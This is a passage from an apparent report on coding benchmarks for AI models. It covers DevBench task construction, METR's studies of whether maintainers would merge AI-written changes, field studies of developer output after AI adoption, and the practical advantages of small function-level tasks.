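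The tasks contain no developers' code, for privacy reasons. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 wrote 2,052 candidate tasks, and 1,800 remained after automatic checks and human review, 300 for each of six programming languages. A model sees the code before a gap, and sometimes the code after it, and must fill the gap so that the program passes hidden tests.

GPT-5.5 scored highest both overall (43.5 percent) and on API usage (37.5 percent). The researchers deliberately looked for difficult situations and gave all six categories equal weight, so these figures don't mean that developers reject more than half of its suggestions. The API tasks also differ from BigCodeBench's in that their Python examples use modules that come with the language, such as `csv` and `weakref`, rather than pandas or Matplotlib.

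Scores on API usage were only weakly related to scores on inferring the purpose of code (rank correlation 0.16). This suggests that knowing how to call a function and understanding the surrounding program are largely separate abilities, so testing one is a poor substitute for testing the other.

Problems with the evaluation may also have lowered the scores. Human reviewers judged whether each task was useful, realistic, difficult and in the right category, but their criteria did not include whether the tests would accept other correct solutions. In C#, the answers from Mistral Medium 3.5, an open-weight model, had a similarity of 0.00 to the reference solutions. Even incorrect C# code would share some words with them, so the evaluation software may have failed to collect the model's answers.

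### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A project's maintainers, who run it and decide which changes to accept, may reject a change that passes every test. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, four maintainers reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Of these, 265 had passed the tests from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

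They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and they accepted only 68 percent of these. To allow for such disagreement between reviewers, METR divided the two rates:

$$\text{adjusted merge rate} = \frac{\text{share of tasks with an acceptable AI change}}{\text{share of human changes accepted}}$$

If the maintainers would accept a model's changes for 34 percent of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50 percent. The adjusted rates averaged 24 percentage points below the models' test scores. Even after the adjustment, about half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

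Some changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, and the maintainers rejected them for these faults, which the tests had missed. Other changes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which can make code harder to maintain. GPT-5 had more of these quality problems than the Anthropic models in the study.

The maintainers ignored missing tests, which favored the agents, but the agents could not revise their changes after receiving comments, as human developers usually can. METR does not interpret the gap as a fundamental limit and suggests that better instructions could close much of it. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so current models may do considerably better.

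An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), estimated how much work such changes still need. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38 percent of its attempts at 18 tasks from two large projects. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the model's changes, including four that had passed, and considered none ready to merge. The four that passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main functionality that the project's tests had missed.

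METR's staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish a change that had passed, compared with the 1.3 hours per task the original developers had taken. An unacceptable change can therefore still save time, although understanding the agent's code takes time too. Four changes are also too few for a reliable estimate.

### What changed when developers used AI

Two field studies measured what happened after developers adopted AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief wanted to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

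After accounting for company-wide changes, the researchers associate AI use with an increase of about 46 percent. The true effect is uncertain because the developers chose when and how much to use the tools. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14 and 18 percent, and neither result was statistically significant by the usual standard.

The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, but this measure misses undiscovered faults and code that is hard to maintain.

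Adopting AI raised output by an estimated 44 percent in projects started since 2022 and 12 percent in older ones, though the increase in older projects was not statistically significant. The difference may be because older projects are harder for AI tools to understand. But newer projects also use more modern technology, and He and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured more stages of the work. They studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. These are the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

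| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects contributed to | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Together with autonomous agents, the tools raised commits by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the human work of reviewing and releasing software limits the final output. In Eastwood's article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026), Demirer blames workflows that date from before AI. The number of new apps also rose in three of the four app marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps did not.

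Part of the decline from lines of code to releases may occur because AI agents write more lines than people to do the same thing. If so, the first row of the table overstates the extra work. The data also come mainly from public projects and leave out software that companies develop for internal use.

Neither field study can validate or refute a function-level benchmark such as BigCodeBench, because neither measured how well the model used libraries. Both measured the effect of adopting a whole tool, which combines a model with software that can read files, run code and submit changes. A model could write every library call correctly without increasing the number of releases if nobody has time to review its code. Developers could also release more because an agent finds the right files faster, even if its pandas code is no better than before.

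Demirer and colleagues found that the increase in commits among early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, became much larger after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Yet on the full BigCodeBench, the model scored only about two percentage points higher in IQuest's report than Claude 4 Opus did in the SWE-IF study. The two scores come from different evaluations, but they don't suggest a large improvement in library use. If the new model caused the larger increase, the reason was probably something that BigCodeBench measures poorly or not at all.

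He and colleagues could not separate the effect of new models from developers' growing experience, because developers used the tools more heavily as the models improved. To measure how a model's library skills affect developers' output, researchers would have to randomly assign developers to models that differ mainly in those skills, then follow the developers' code changes through review and release.

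### The case for small tasks

Small tasks take little compute to run. On SWE-Bench Pro, the open-weight model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one agent program and 2.6 million with another, and each attempt could take up to 50 minutes. In DevBench, the missing code averages about 12 lines and 108 tokens. If a model's programs for all 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks averaged that length, they would total about 100,000 tokens, not counting the prompts and any reasoning. Automated tests also avoid the cost of expert reviewers, whom METR paid by the hour.

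BigCodeBench's low cost makes it practical to repeat a measurement. One study of small models generated 50 programs for each task, which would be very expensive with an agent that uses millions of tokens per attempt. Repetition is also valuable for agents. Dan and colleagues ran three models with three agent programs each, and about 65 percent of the variation in success remained after they accounted for the task, the model and the agent program. With that much variation, one attempt per task isn't enough to reliably detect a small improvement.

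Researchers can also change only one condition of a small task, as VersionExec does with library versions and SWE-IF does with added instructions. In a large project, a different library version could break many unrelated features at once, making the cause of a failure harder to identify.

Repository-level scores also depend on the agent software. Inkling, an open-weight model, solved between 84.1 and 91.6 percent of the revised SWE-Bench Pro tasks, depending on which agent software it used. When a model writes a single function directly, no agent software affects the score, although the prompt and the grader still can.

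If an agent fails to add refunds to a sales report, it may have misunderstood the request, overlooked a file or passed the wrong argument to pandas. A ten-line function involves no other files to overlook, and a person can quickly find why it failed. Faulty instructions and tests are also easier to find for one function than for a change to four files.
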